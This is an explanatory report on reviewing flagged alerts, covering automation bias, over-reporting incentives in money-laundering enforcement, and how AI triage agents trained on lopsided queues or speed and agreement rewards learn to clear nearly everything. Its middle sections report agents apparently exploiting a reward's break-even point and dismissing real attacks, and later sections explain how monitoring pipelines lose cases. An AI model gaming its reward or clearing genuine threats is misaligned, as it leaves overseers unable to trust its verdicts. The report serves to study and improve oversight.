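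There is better evidence on how effort affects decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. Many review tools make one choice harder in the same way, for instance by offering a single button to accept "benign" and a long form to escalate. Making both choices equally easy would be a simple improvement, and any longer form could come after the decision. The experiment used an ordinary labelling task, so the size of the effect on trained investigators is unknown.

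Blame also gives reviewers a reason to follow the triage agent's advice even when they doubt it. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the agent is solely responsible for the mistake, while one who wrongly agrees can point out that the agent made the same mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that accountability seems to affect the size and persistence of automation bias, but harsher penalties wouldn't necessarily help. Reviewers who are punished only for missed cases are safest escalating everything, and those punished only for wasted investigations are safest clearing alerts. It would be fairer to judge whether a decision was reasonable given what the reviewer could see, although that takes much more of a manager's time than counting errors.

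### Keeping human judgement independent

Rotation could mean regularly having people do the automated task themselves, or moving them between queues. The first has reasonable support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which proposes a theory of complacency, treats it as well established that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. For alert reviewers, that might mean a weekly batch of flags without the agent's verdicts. The experiments on returning control don't test moving people between queues, which could make matters worse if reviewers lose their knowledge of what is normal in a particular queue.

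A second reader, like a second monitor, adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is more likely when both readers have seen the same wrong verdict. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so just adding a person does not reliably prevent it. It would be better to hide both the agent's verdict and the first reader's decision from the second reader.

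A label may influence people even if it gives no verdict on a particular case. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that using AI to sort scans by expected cancer rate could change how much evidence radiologists demand without their realizing it. Similarly, a reviewer might want more evidence before escalating a flag they know came from the agent's "low-risk" pile.

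Asking reviewers for written reasons is popular, but the evidence for it is weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking as a possible remedy for automation bias, and having to write a reason might encourage such thinking. However, security staff in Moosmann and colleagues' study usually reached the right verdict but hardly ever justified it correctly. Reviewers may think of a reason after they decide, or paraphrase the agent's explanation.

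Giving reasons also takes time, so requiring them for only one choice pushes people toward the other. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* says a US Treasury official acknowledged American banks' complaint that supervisors expected an "increasingly onerous" amount of paperwork for decisions not to report a customer. Guidance from October 2025, which the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) publishes, says that banks don't have to document such a decision. That removes an incentive to file a report just to avoid justifying a decision not to, but it may also leave auditors with less to examine.

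The remaining option is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing", a term for designs that make people think about a problem before or while they receive advice. It addresses automation bias directly, since reviewers can't defer to a verdict they haven't seen. A company could ask reviewers for a probability of harm, show them the agent's verdict, and then let them revise their estimate. The size of the revisions would show how much the agent influences reviewers, and comparing the revisions with known outcomes would show whether that influence makes their estimates more accurate.

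If people have to read all 10,009 flags before seeing the agent's verdicts, the company saves nothing on reviews. It could instead have people read first for all 108 flags that the agent calls suspicious and for a small share of the rest. There is little direct evidence about how well this works in alert queues, and reviewers might start guessing what the agent will say.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

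Bad incentives can also affect whole organisations. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how fines for unreported money laundering can lead banks to report so much that their reports become useless. "Crying wolf" here means sending too many warnings, whereas the cry-wolf effect is the effect on the people who receive them.

The model has a bank and a government. The bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it a high or low signal of laundering, and then decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank files a report but not the signal. It chooses how hard to investigate and fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report. The bank faces no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

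Suppose, for example, that 1% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Among 10,000 transactions, 1,080 will have a high signal, and 90 of those will be laundering. The remaining 8,920 will have a low signal, and 10 of those, or 1 in 892, will be laundering.

The bank will report even a low-signal transaction if the fine it expects for staying silent exceeds the cost of a report:

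chance of laundering × chance that the government proves it × fine > cost of reporting

If a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 1% of the laundering in unreported low-signal transactions, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million. If monitoring costs $1 per transaction and the fine is below about $131,000, the bank will do better not to monitor at all. Only fines between these two limits lead the bank to monitor and to report just the high signals.

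In the model, the cost of an investigation rises with the square of the effort, so the government's best effort is proportional to the chance that a transaction is laundering. With the numbers above, reporting everything has the following effect:

| | Bank reports high signals only | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | 1 in 12 | 1 in 100 |
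| Chance that the government uncovers the truth about a reported transaction | 74% | 9% |
| Laundering cases prosecuted, out of 100 | 67 | 9 |

The bank has reported all 100 cases of laundering, but the government prosecutes far fewer of them. The government has learned nothing about which transactions are suspicious, and would have done just as well with no reports.

Takáts proposes lower fines, and a fee for each report so that banks take account of how their reports dilute everyone else's. In the example, a $200 fee would raise the upper limit on the fine from $8.9 million to about $26.8 million, while a rule that made the bank spend $80 documenting every decision not to report would lower it to about $1.8 million. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more unreported transactions, so a bank that doesn't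 report is already more likely to be fined.

American data fit this story loosely. Takáts found that the number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the decline began before 2002, when FinCEN issued its first fines for failures to report, although other penalties had already risen. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities for unrelated reasons.

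*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports in Italy before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but it is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure helps up to a point. Banks may also learn from inspectors as well as fear them. A rise in reporting is therefore not enough to show that banks are crying wolf.

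The model's most doubtful assumption is that a report is only a yes or a no. Real reports include a description, and investigators can search them and start with the strongest. Extra reports do less damage if the bank says honestly how worried it is. The same should be true inside a company whose reviewers escalate too much for fear of blame. If each escalation came with a probability, investigators could better decide which to examine first, provided that reviewers didn't exaggerate to protect themselves.

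American regulators are now trying to weaken the incentive to over-report. FinCEN proposed new rules in April 2026, and Treasury officials criticised the existing system for too often measuring success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The Federal Reserve followed with a similar proposal in July. The proposals would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In Takáts's model, this lowers the expected fine for a single missed case, which should reduce defensive reporting unless the fine falls so far that banks stop monitoring properly.

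## Why AI triage agents learn to clear everything

So far, the triage agent in the transcript example has recognised 90% of true flags, but training can easily produce a much worse one. An agent that clears all 10,009 flags unread makes only 9 mistakes a month, so it is right 99.9% of the time. An agent that catches all 9 true flags but wrongly escalates 10 false ones makes 10 mistakes, so it would look worse to a company that only counts right and wrong verdicts.

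### Training on mostly harmless flags

Training adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the correct ones. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for sorting items into classes, each example pushes the model's score up or down in proportion to the error. Suppose an untrained agent gives every flag a 50% chance of being harmful. Each of the 9 true flags pushes the score up as hard as each of the 10,000 false ones pushes it down, so the total downward push is about 1,100 times as strong. The pushes balance only when the average score has fallen to 0.09%. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) describes earlier research in which the common class dominated the first steps of training in this way, and warns that under extreme imbalance a model may end up always predicting the common class.

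A score of 0.09% is correct for an average flag. The agent clears everything because someone has told it to escalate only when harm is more likely than not. At the cost-based cut-off of 1 in 20,000 from the earlier example, an agent that scored every flag at 0.09% would escalate all of them. Changing the cut-off is easy, but it can't separate harmful flags from harmless ones if the agent never learned the difference. Mor (2025) shows in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* that when models are large enough to fit their training data perfectly, noise from the common class can overwhelm what they learn about the rare one.

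One experiment produced a near-collapse at a much milder imbalance. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from hospital discharge summaries which patients would be readmitted. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn rewards. After this stage, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, although 22% were readmitted, and it performed worse than before. Training on equal numbers of each outcome prevented the collapse. Balancing made little difference on two other tasks, even though the rarest answer in one of them made up only 11% of cases. The hospital task was by far the hardest of the three, so a model may be more likely to collapse when it can barely tell the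 classes apart.

The training method can also make a collapse hard to reverse. Zhou and colleagues used a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer each question several times and favours the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are the same, none is above average and the model learns nothing. Suppose a triage agent escalates a true case only 1% of the time. In 92% of groups of eight attempts, it would clear the case every time, so it would usually learn nothing even from the few true cases in the data.

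### Rewards for agreement and speed

A company that doesn't know which flags are harmful may reward its agent for agreeing with past reviewers. Suppose those reviewers escalated 6.3 of the 9 true flags and 109 false ones, like the stricter reviewers in the earlier comparison. An agent that cleared everything would agree with them on 98.85% of flags. A perfect agent would agree on 98.88%, because it would disagree with them about the 2.7 true flags they missed and the 109 false ones they escalated. An agent that copied the reviewers, including their mistakes, would earn the highest reward.

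Rewarding speed has a similar effect. Suppose a right verdict earns one point, and careful investigation would let the agent catch 8.1 of the 9 true flags with no false escalations. Compared with clearing everything, its share of right verdicts would rise by only 0.08 percentage points, which adds about 0.0008 points of reward per flag. If the reward deducts even 0.001 points per flag for the time an investigation takes, the agent earns more by clearing everything unread. This calculation only compares the rewards, and a real agent might not find the shortcut.

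Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a more careful reward on a simulated company network. The agent earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. Passing an attack to a human reviewer earned half a point, and passing on a false alarm earned nothing. (Smaller terms rewarded it for citing the right evidence.) If p is the chance that an alert is real, the average rewards are:

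closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

passing to a reviewer: 0.5p

Closing an alert therefore earns a higher expected reward whenever p is below 40%. An agent that maximised this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

Canale first trained a small model to imitate correct answers, leaving ten types of attack out of the training data. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from those unseen types. After reinforcement learning with the reward above, that figure rose to between 43% and 86% across six runs. A second round of imitation in place of reinforcement learning lowered it to 13%. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse on familiar attacks. But when Canale included every attack type in the training data, one run of reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%, so the method doesn't always make a model close more attacks.

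Canale hypothesizes that the model learned to exploit the 40% break-even point. The results fit this hypothesis, but the experiment could not test it directly. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five moves the break-even point to about 15%, but two runs with this change gave mixed results. GRPO may have cancelled part of the change because it rescales rewards within each group of answers. If a group contains only closures and referrals, each closure ends up equally far below the group's average whatever the size of the penalty. In the transcript example, where 0.09% of flags are real, the penalty would have to exceed 1,110 points for referral to have the higher expected reward.

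### Learning from past decisions

In many queues, the only training labels are the decisions in the case files. Anti-money-laundering models typically learn to predict suspicious activity reports instead of confirmed crime, according to *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026). *AMLgentex* (2025), which generates artificial data for money-laundering research, deliberately includes the resulting label errors. For example, a laundering case that an investigator wrongly closed is labeled harmless.

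These errors can build up if a company retrains its agent on decisions that the previous agent influenced. Suppose people at first read every flag in the transcript example and recognise 6.3 of the 9 true ones each month. They record the other 2.7 as harmless. The first agent learns from these records and passes on 90% of the kinds of case marked harmful. It clears the other 10%, which are then recorded as harmless too, and the next agent learns from the new records.

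| Who screened the flags | True flags filed as harmful | True flags filed as harmless | Share of true flags caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 6.3 | 2.7 | 70% |
| First agent, then reviewers | 5.7 | 3.3 | 63% |
| Second agent, then reviewers | 5.1 | 3.9 | 57% |
| Third agent, then reviewers | 4.6 | 4.4 | 51% |
| Sixth agent, then reviewers | 3.3 | 5.7 | 37% |
| Twelfth agent, then reviewers | 1.8 | 7.2 | 20% |

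Each of these agents has a recall of 90% when tested against the files it learned from. The company would see no decline in measured recall, although true recall on flags falls from 70% to 20%.

The steep fall depends on the pessimistic assumption that each agent misses whole kinds of cases and the next agent never learns them. If the agents and reviewers missed cases at random, every kind would still appear in the files, and the share caught would stay at about 63%. Keeping older files in the training data would also slow the decline.

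The theory of selective labels covers a closely related problem. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the one that complete outcomes would produce, even if its decisions don't change anyone's behaviour. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) models the same kind of gap over several rounds of training. An alert queue can be worse than a lender's files, because it can record a cleared flag as "harmless" when the lender would leave the outcome of a refused loan blank. An easy improvement would be to record cleared flags as "unknown" unless someone has confirmed that they were harmless.

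Models can also learn to flag too much. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) explains that in fraud detection, a missed fraud usually comes to light later, but nobody verifies the transactions that the model classified as fraud. Legitimate transactions among them stay in the data as examples of fraud, which would teach later models to block more of them. Whether a model drifts towards clearing or flagging therefore depends on which of its mistakes people discover.

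*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023) points out that there is no such loop if the retraining data don't depend on the model's decisions. A company could get some data of this kind by having people judge a random sample of flags without seeing the agent's verdicts. No one yet knows how fast agents in working alert queues deteriorate without such data.

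### Making true flags count for more

The most direct remedy for imbalance is to weight each error by how much harm it does. A weight of 1,111 on each true flag would make the 9 true flags count as much as the 10,000 false ones. But the weighting also magnifies labeling mistakes. If the company treats every past escalation as harmful, 109 of the 115 or so heavily weighted examples will be false flags, and the agent will mostly learn which harmless activity worries reviewers. It would be better to give the extra weight only to cases that an investigation has confirmed as harmful, even though there are few.

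Another approach is to train with a loss that an agent can't minimize by clearing everything. *A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance* (2026) uses one based on the product of the shares of present and absent employees that a model identifies correctly. A model that predicts that everyone will turn up gets a product of zero, and the closer it comes to doing so, the more strongly the absent examples shift its training the other way. This could work for alerts, but only about one in 35 training batches of 32 flags would contain a true one, so the company would still have to choose its batches carefully.

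Resampling changes the mix of examples instead of their weights. Zhou and colleagues did this with balanced batches. A company could discard all but 9 of the false flags, but then the agent would see very little of the harmless activity it has to recognise. If the company instead showed the agent each of the 9 true flags about 1,100 times, the agent might just memorise them.

The company can avoid this shortage by rewarding the agent for catching known harmful cases, adding as many as it can find or construct. These rewards also don't depend on what past reviewers noticed. But the agent may learn to catch only those kinds of harm. Even before reinforcement learning, Canale's model wrongly closed 11% of alerts from familiar attacks and 36% from unfamiliar ones, so a company should test its agent on kinds of harm that it kept out of training.

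Abstention lets the agent leave uncertain flags to a person. If it abstained on 5% of the flags in the example, reviewers would have about 500 more to read, at a cost of $25,000 a month. This helps only if the agent is uncertain about the flags it would otherwise get wrong. Abstention may be needed most for the rarest kinds of case. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a language model's accuracy at diagnosing diseases fell almost to zero for the rarest ones. Canale's trained models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because all of their training examples did, so a rule based on stated confidence could not have told uncertain answers from the rest. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict and checking it on separate alerts, but did not test this.

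A fixed rule can also take some decisions away from the agent, for instance by sending all of the highest-risk flags straight to people. This protects those flags from the agent's mistakes, but it means the agent saves reviewers less work.

### Correcting a score for the base rate

An agent that has trained on balanced data gives scores that are far too high for a live queue. Bayes' rule provides the correction. Write s for the agent's score, t for the share of harmful examples in its training data, p for the share of live flags that are harmful, and q for the corrected score:

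q / (1 − q) = s / (1 − s) × [p / (1 − p)] / [t / (1 − t)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a flag is harmful, based on training data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless flags. In the example, there are only 9 harmful flags for every 10,000 harmless ones, which is odds of 0.0009. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.0009, or 0.0081, so the flag has about a 0.8% chance of being harmful. The table gives the correction for other scores.

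| Score after balanced training | Chance that the flag is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 47% |
| 0.9999 | 90% |

A flag with a raw score of 0.5 is only as likely to be harmful as the average flag. A flag that scores 0.9 is still worth a $50 review if the review would prevent more than about $6,200 of harm when the flag is real.

p has to be the base rate among flags, because the agent reads only flags. Using the base rate among all transcripts, one in a million, would make the corrected score about 900 times too low. If the company's estimate of p is ten times too high, low corrected scores will also be about ten times too high. The correction doesn't change the order of the flags, so a team can skip it if it simply reads the top 2,000, but not if it compares scores with costs.

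The formula assumes that the scores were accurate for the training mix and that only the mix has changed. If live attacks look different from those in the training data, the formula will give a precise-looking number that is wrong.

### Agents that escalate everything

The remedies for an agent that clears everything can produce one that escalates everything. An agent that can't tell the example's flags apart would give each a 0.09% chance of being harmful. Under Canale's reward, it would clear every flag if the penalty for clearing a true one were 1,100 points, but pass all 10,009 to a reviewer if the penalty were 1,120. The higher penalty would leave the company with as many flags to read as if it had no agent, and neither penalty makes the agent any better at recognising harm.

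Real agents show this tendency less strongly. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated security cases, of which 60% were real incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents but dismissed only 73.4% of the false alarms. About 84% of its escalations in the test were correct. At the same rates, it would escalate 8.7 true and 2,660 false flags in the transcript example, so only about 1 in 300 of its escalations would be real.

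Such an agent might still be the better choice. Reviewing its escalations would cost about $133,000 a month, compared with $5,400 for the usual triage agent in the example. If reviewers recognise 70% of true cases in both queues, the company would pay about $286,000 for each extra case it caught, which is worthwhile if a missed case costs $1 million.

An agent's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes are mostly misses or false escalations. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), nine language models were 94–98% accurate on the same judging task, but the share of each model's mistakes that were too lenient ranged from 39% to 97%. A company choosing a triage agent should likewise look at misses and false escalations separately, although the task in the paper was not alert triage.

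### How AI triage performs in security tests

Canale also tested commercial models as triage agents without training them on the queue. They closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed alerts for real attacks. The earlier stages had detected 39 attacks. A version of Gemini 4 removed every alert for 12 of them, and a smaller Gemini model did so for 17, so those attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue.

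A fuller system, in which a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, did much better. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it, though it missed 4 of 23 in a second set of simulations. In the first set, it closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each attack had set off at least one other alert that stayed open. An attack that sets off only one alert, like the insider's cryptocurrency mining at the supercomputing centre, would be missed if that alert were closed.

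*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) found that agents may clear too much even without training on a lopsided queue. The study tested five agent designs, all built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on 1,247 alerts, 18% of them from attacks. The agents could search the surrounding logs before deciding. The best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

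The agents often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was false. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. With fewer attacks in the queue, a smaller share of these dismissals would have been wrong, and the habit would have looked even safer.

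More deliberation didn't help. One design reviewed its own verdicts, correcting 25 but changing 132 from right to wrong, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. Another investigated each alert three times and took a majority vote, but missed 54% of attack alerts. Repeated answers from one model tend to share mistakes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that a standard statistical method that treats such answers as independent underestimated the model's total error in all 42 settings they tested.

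Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The system can close an alert only if the search has been thorough enough or has found positive evidence that the alert is harmless. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 1.2% of harmless ones, whereas the triage agent in the transcript example is assumed to miss 10% and wrongly escalate 1%.

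The test was easier than it appears from these figures. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that escalated only alerts from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false escalations. The debate between agents may not explain much of the improvement. On a smaller set of alerts, the investigating agent alone caught as many attacks as the whole system, though it made more false escalations.

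Results also depended heavily on the underlying model. With the same instructions, Gemma4 31B caught every attack in the smaller set but escalated about 13% of harmless alerts, while GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attacks.

### The money-laundering benchmark

*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports the newest results for banking. Bretton AI, which sells AI services to banks, tested 14 leading models on 79 first-line investigations. To pass a case, a model had to make the correct escalation decision and write an accurate record that could justify it. Gemini 4 Argon passed the most cases, 43%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 40% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 37%.

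Many failures came from inadequate written records. On average, the models reached the same decision as the human analysts in 65% of attempts, but did so with an adequate record in only 28%. The average pass rate was 13% for cases with ten or more counterparties, and in 24 of the 79 cases, every model failed. For 11 of the models, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than errors in handling the data. They often noticed the warning signs but misjudged what the signs meant.

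Eight of the 14 models missed escalations more often than they made false ones, which is some evidence that models lean towards clearing, though far from all of them did. The benchmark measures agreement with analysts, who can be wrong. Randall doesn't report how many of the 79 cases needed escalation, so it is unclear whether 65% is better than clearing every case.

Bretton has a commercial interest in how difficult banks think this work is, although poor results for general-purpose models don't show that its own product does better. In a separate test by Cove Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, even the best models gave the wrong risk rating in a third of 110 fraud scenarios (O’Donoghue, 2026, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*).

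### Testing at realistic base rates

Real cases were far more common in the security tests than in a live queue. They made up 57% of the alerts in Canale's first test of commercial models and 18% in the main test by Tsegai and colleagues. A second test of the Tsegai system used 337 alerts, of which 20 (5.9%) came from attacks, and the system missed one. Even 5.9% is about 66 times the 0.09% in the transcript example, and no published test of AI triage appears to have used a share close to that low.

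This is less of a problem for an agent that judges each flag separately than for a person. Such an agent can't get bored or learn from a long run of false flags, so its recall should stay the same if the true cases are similar, and the company can recalculate its precision for the live base rate. But an agent that keeps notes on earlier flags, or is told in its instructions that nearly all alerts are false, might become stricter, as human reviewers do. That is conjecture, but a company could test it quite cheaply. A test with 100 true flags at the example's base rate would need about 111,000 flags. It would cost about $12,000 at the 11 cents per alert that Tsegai and colleagues' system cost, whereas human reviews at $50 each would cost $5.6 million.

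## Planting known cases in the queue

To estimate how many true cases it misses, a company can plant known, harmful-looking cases in the live flow and see whether anyone catches them. These planted cases are called seeded positives, or seeds. Airports use this method the most, but the idea is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to suggestions about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent described in 1964.

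### From choosing a harm to withdrawing the case

The team starts by choosing which kinds of harm to test, preferably from a list ranked by risk. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) examined two offices of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) that send undercover testers through US airport security with fake weapons. One office used the agency's risk assessments to plan its tests, while the other relied largely on professional judgement. Officials at the second office said they reviewed results often enough to know which procedures needed testing, but past results can only show weaknesses against threats that someone has already tried.

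A planted transcript needs ordinary work around the harmful step, and a planted bank customer needs an address, an income and an account history. A colleague who did not build the case should check that it contains enough evidence for a careful reviewer to escalate it. Otherwise, a miss may only mean that the case was badly built. Before the test begins, the team should also write down the correct answer and its rules for discarding results. TSA's Inspection office does this so that nobody can discard results later to get the answer they want. For example, it excludes results from officers who have already faced the same test item.

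The seeds then enter the queue, and only a few people outside the review team should know which items are seeds. Their case numbers, timestamps and file formats should match those of real items. Keeping a test secret also means limiting gossip. GAO watched Inspection's testers notify an airport's security director just before they began, test several checkpoints at once, and leave after the first round. The office's managers said that once officers at one checkpoint know about a test, there is no reliable way to stop the news from spreading.

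For each planted case, the team records whether the monitor flagged it, what the triage agent decided, whether a reviewer opened it, and how long the review took.

Withdrawing a seed needs the most care. The software should intercept it after the reviewer escalates it but before anyone outside the review team acts on it. A bank has to intercept it before anyone files a suspicious activity report, a security team before staff disconnect a server, and an AI company before someone halts an agent or suspends a customer. Someone who knows which cases are planted should be on call in case the interception fails. That person should also check that the reviewer escalated the planted activity, not something real they found beside it.

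The team must withdraw every planted case from the files, including the missed ones. If a planted case stayed on file as "harmless", the next triage agent would learn to clear similar cases, and any left as "harmful" would inflate the company's count of real cases.

Someone also has to be responsible for fixing what the tests find. Between 2015 and September 2018, Inspection submitted nine weaknesses to a TSA process for resolving them. By then the process had formally resolved none, and in some cases officials had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

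### What each entry point measures

The table shows how many of 50 seeds the company in the transcript example would catch on average, depending on the stage at which the seeds enter. The figures use the same recall as before (90% each for the monitor and the triage agent, 70% for reviewers) and assume that seeds are exactly as hard to catch as true cases.

| Where the seeds enter | What the result measures | Caught out of 50 |
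|---|---|---|
| Raw activity | Monitor, triage agent and reviewers together | 28 |
| The triage agent's queue | Triage agent and reviewers | 32 |
| The reviewers' queue | Reviewers only | 35 |

Seeds that enter as raw activity give the best estimate of end-to-end recall, and tracking them lets the team see where cases get lost. But fewer of them reach the later stages. Of 50 seeds, about 40 would reach a reviewer, so a team that mainly wants to test its reviewers should plant seeds directly in their queue. Those seeds should resemble cases that the monitor and the agent would pass on, because unusually obvious cases would make the reviewers look better than they are.

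Even a seed in the raw activity may not test the monitor's coverage. If an engineer pastes a transcript into the monitor's input, the test doesn't show whether the monitor would have received it otherwise. To test coverage, someone has to carry out the activity in the real system, using dummy data or money that never leaves the bank.

Airports use the methods at both ends of the table. Software adds a false weapon to an X-ray image to test only the person looking at the screen, while undercover testers carry fake weapons to test the whole checkpoint. Roth (2015), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told Congress that the department's undercover tests measured the system as a whole, and that the failures came from technology and procedures as well as human error.

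### How many seeds are enough

If 50 seeds reach the triage agent and it passes on 45, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 79% to 96%. (Wilson's interval works better than the simple plus-or-minus formula when a share is close to 0% or 100%.) The agent might therefore be passing on anywhere from 7.1 to 8.6 of the example's 9 true flags a month, on average. Narrowing the interval to about three percentage points either side would take around 400 seeds.

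Detecting a change takes even more. Write p₁ for recall before the change and p₂ for recall after it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs roughly:

seeds in each period = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

By this calculation, the company would need about 200 seeds before the change and 200 after it to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. With 50 in each period, it would detect that fall less than a third of the time. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, it would need about 680 in each period.

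A company that already knows the agent's normal recall can plant fewer seeds. If recall is normally 90%, the company could plant 50 seeds a month and investigate whenever the agent misses 10 or more. This would cause a false alarm in about one month in 40. If recall fell to 80%, the company would have a 56% chance of detecting the drop in the first month and an 80% chance of detecting it within two months.

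These figures hold only if each seed is a separate test. Fifty seeds made from five templates, with only the names changed, may provide little more information than five seeds. Splitting the seeds by kind of harm also makes each result less certain. If the agent catches all 10 seeds of one kind, its recall on that kind could still be as low as 72%.

At the example's prices, agent reviews of 200 seeds would cost $20 and human reviews would cost $10,000. Building the seeds would take additional work.

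### False weapons in airport X-rays

Threat Image Projection (TIP) is the largest seeding programme with published results. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, typically 1–4% of them. When the screener reports a threat, the software shows whether it was an added image. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image, since the bag could also contain a real threat.

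Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million threat image projection (TIP) tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had results from 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests, with the odds of finding the real item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in score. This is good evidence that planted cases can measure something useful about real detection.

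The scores overstated how well screeners found real items, though. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones. Part of the gap may be due to the difficulty of the covert tests, since detection fell sharply as the tests became more complex. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of projected threats should not be expected to find 90% of real ones. It is safer to use such scores to compare people or periods.

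Comparing individual reviewers takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average score was below 90%. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job, which took an average of 214 tests. If each of the 67 reviewers in the transcript example needed 100 seeds every six months, the company would have to plant about 1,100 a month and spend about $56,000 reviewing them. Most alert queues can therefore use seeds to judge a team but not its individual members.

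Scores also rose over the four years, and by the end it took 189 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7, compared with 93 at the start. The airport had about 1,000 images for each type of machine and replaced at least 10% of them a year. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The data don't show which, and this is a problem for any programme that reuses its planted cases.

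Seeds can also show when people tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2% at first, but the decline sped up as the shift went on. A team reviewing case files could plant seeds at different times of day, although it would need several thousand to detect a 2% drop.

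### Measuring reviewers and keeping them alert

Adding 50 seeds to the 10,009 flags in the example raises the share of harmful-looking items from 0.09% to 0.6%. That may be enough to measure the team's recall roughly. Seeds might also improve the team's performance, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, but with 50 seeds a reviewer would still see only one harmful-looking item in about 170.

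The experiments that improved detection used far more targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes one by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which held a weapon. The researchers added ten bursts of 40 images. Half of the images in each burst held a weapon, and people learned after each answer whether they were right. They then missed rare weapons at no higher a rate than frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, so the bursts had mainly made them more willing to report a weapon. Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of people who check cell samples for cervical cancer, found that bursts also made people better at telling targets from harmless items.

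Feedback during the bursts seems to matter. In the skin-lesion study, *How one block of trials influences the next*, a block with many cancers made people more willing to report cancer in the next block, but only if they had received feedback.

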